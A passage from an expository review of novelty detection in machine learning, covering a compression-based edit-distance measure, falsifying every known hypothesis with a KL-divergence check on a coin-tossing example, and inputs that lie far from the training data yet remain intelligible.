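CLIPN was much better at using descriptions but accepted most of the unknown images. Parameswaran and colleagues note that CLIP's original training data probably included pictures of the described classes, so the comparison is uneven. The two-stage method had the best overall balance on all four data sets they tested, but on three of them its lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

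Some birds counted as unknown because no description on the list matched them. They came from the same collection as the others, and a system could describe many of them by their bills and colours, so "unknown" here does not mean unintelligible.

### How far a model must change

Instead of sorting inputs into cases, we can ask how much a system would have to learn to handle one. Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, proposes measuring how much of a model needs editing. In its simplest form, the measure is

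RED = (C_post − C_pre)/C_post

where C_pre and C_post are the compressed lengths of the best models before and after adaptation. If a model grows from 900 bits to 1,000, the distance is 0.1. If it grows from 400 to 1,000, the distance is 0.6.

The change required to make an input intelligible depends on the task, as Alspector shows with the coronavirus that caused the 2020 pandemic. Knowing that it caused an infectious disease was enough to recommend quarantine and hand washing. Recommending masks also required knowing that it spread through the air, and developing vaccines required details of its molecular structure. The virus was therefore intelligible for some purposes before others. In contrast, a live fish in a desert is surprising but requires little change, because the observer already has the concepts of fish and desert.

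The pattern of errors can suggest which part of a system needs to change. Suppose an astronomer points a telescope at a planet's predicted position. If the light is centred there but unusually spread out, the telescope probably needs better focus. If the light is off centre, Alspector would revise the model that made the prediction. But a misaligned telescope would also move the light off centre, so the astronomer should check the equipment first.

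Alspector acknowledges that the measure still needs theoretical support and experimental tests. Compressed length only approximates the shortest possible description of a model, which no algorithm can calculate in general. Another weakness is that the simple formula gives a distance of zero when one belief replaces another of equal length. It also requires the adapted model, so it cannot be used to flag a strange input when it first arrives. If the sensors never record the important property, editing the model will not recover it.

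### When every known hypothesis is wrong

*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) addresses the problem of warning by treating a system's knowledge as a set of hypotheses about what produced its observations. Evidence can verify a hypothesis, falsify it or leave it undetermined. Novelty means that the evidence has falsified every hypothesis in the set. A blurred portrait may instead leave several identities undetermined, so the system needs more observations before it can conclude that the person is a stranger.

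A system that only compares its hypotheses with one another cannot detect that none of them fits the input. Suppose it knows two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 50% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time, and initially considers them equally likely. It then observes 90 heads in 100 tosses. This result is about 1.4 million times as likely with the 60% coin, so Bayesian updating makes the system almost certain that it has that coin. Yet the 60% coin would produce 90 or more heads less than once in ten billion runs of 100 tosses. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the hypothesis that fits least badly receives nearly all of the probability, much as softmax gives all its probability to known classes.

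Prijatelj and colleagues add a step that checks each hypothesis against the data. One version calculates the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and those the hypothesis predicts. In this example, the divergence is 0.53 bits for the 50% coin and 0.33 bits for the 60% coin. With a threshold of 0.15 bits, the system would reject both hypotheses and conclude that the coin is of an unknown kind.

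They describe this check as equivalent to asking whether the whole sequence has a probability typical of the hypothesis, but the two can disagree. A fair coin gives every sequence of 100 tosses the same probability, so even a sequence with 90 heads would pass the second test.

The check needs repeated observations. After one toss, the observed frequency of heads is either 0% or 100%, so the system would reject both coins immediately. Prijatelj and colleagues therefore require a warm-up period. A single photograph of an unseen species does not provide repeated observations, although a batch of similar photographs might.

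Rejecting every hypothesis also does not reveal what is missing. The 90 heads could come from a new kind of coin or from a faulty counter that recorded most tails as heads. If a coin made of an unknown metal landed heads 60% of the time, no number of tosses would distinguish it from the known coin with the same rate. Prijatelj and colleagues call such hypotheses *observationally equivalent*.

### Far from the data but intelligible, and the reverse

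An input can be far from the training data in feature space and still be intelligible. Mazumder and Liu give the example of a chief executive's salary, which may be far above everyone else's but is not mysterious. If salaries average $50,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, a salary of $2 million is 195 standard deviations above the average. A payroll system that also records job titles can interpret it without any new concept.

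The same can happen with images. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) estimates uncertainty from how typical an image's features are of the class the model chose. It assigned high uncertainty to an unusual picture of a wooden spoon that the model had classified correctly.

An input can also be unintelligible when it is close to the training data. Boult and colleagues mention a version of CartPole in which an invisible pendulum hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. Before a hit, the four readings can be identical to those in ordinary CartPole, and so at zero distance from the training data. But the best push may depend on the pendulum's position, which the readings don't include. A hit changes the pole's angular velocity by more than any push could. A detector that predicted each reading from the previous one could then raise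 an alarm, but too late for the agent to prepare for that hit. To anticipate the next one, the agent would need a sensor for the pendulum or a model that could infer its position from the timing of earlier hits.
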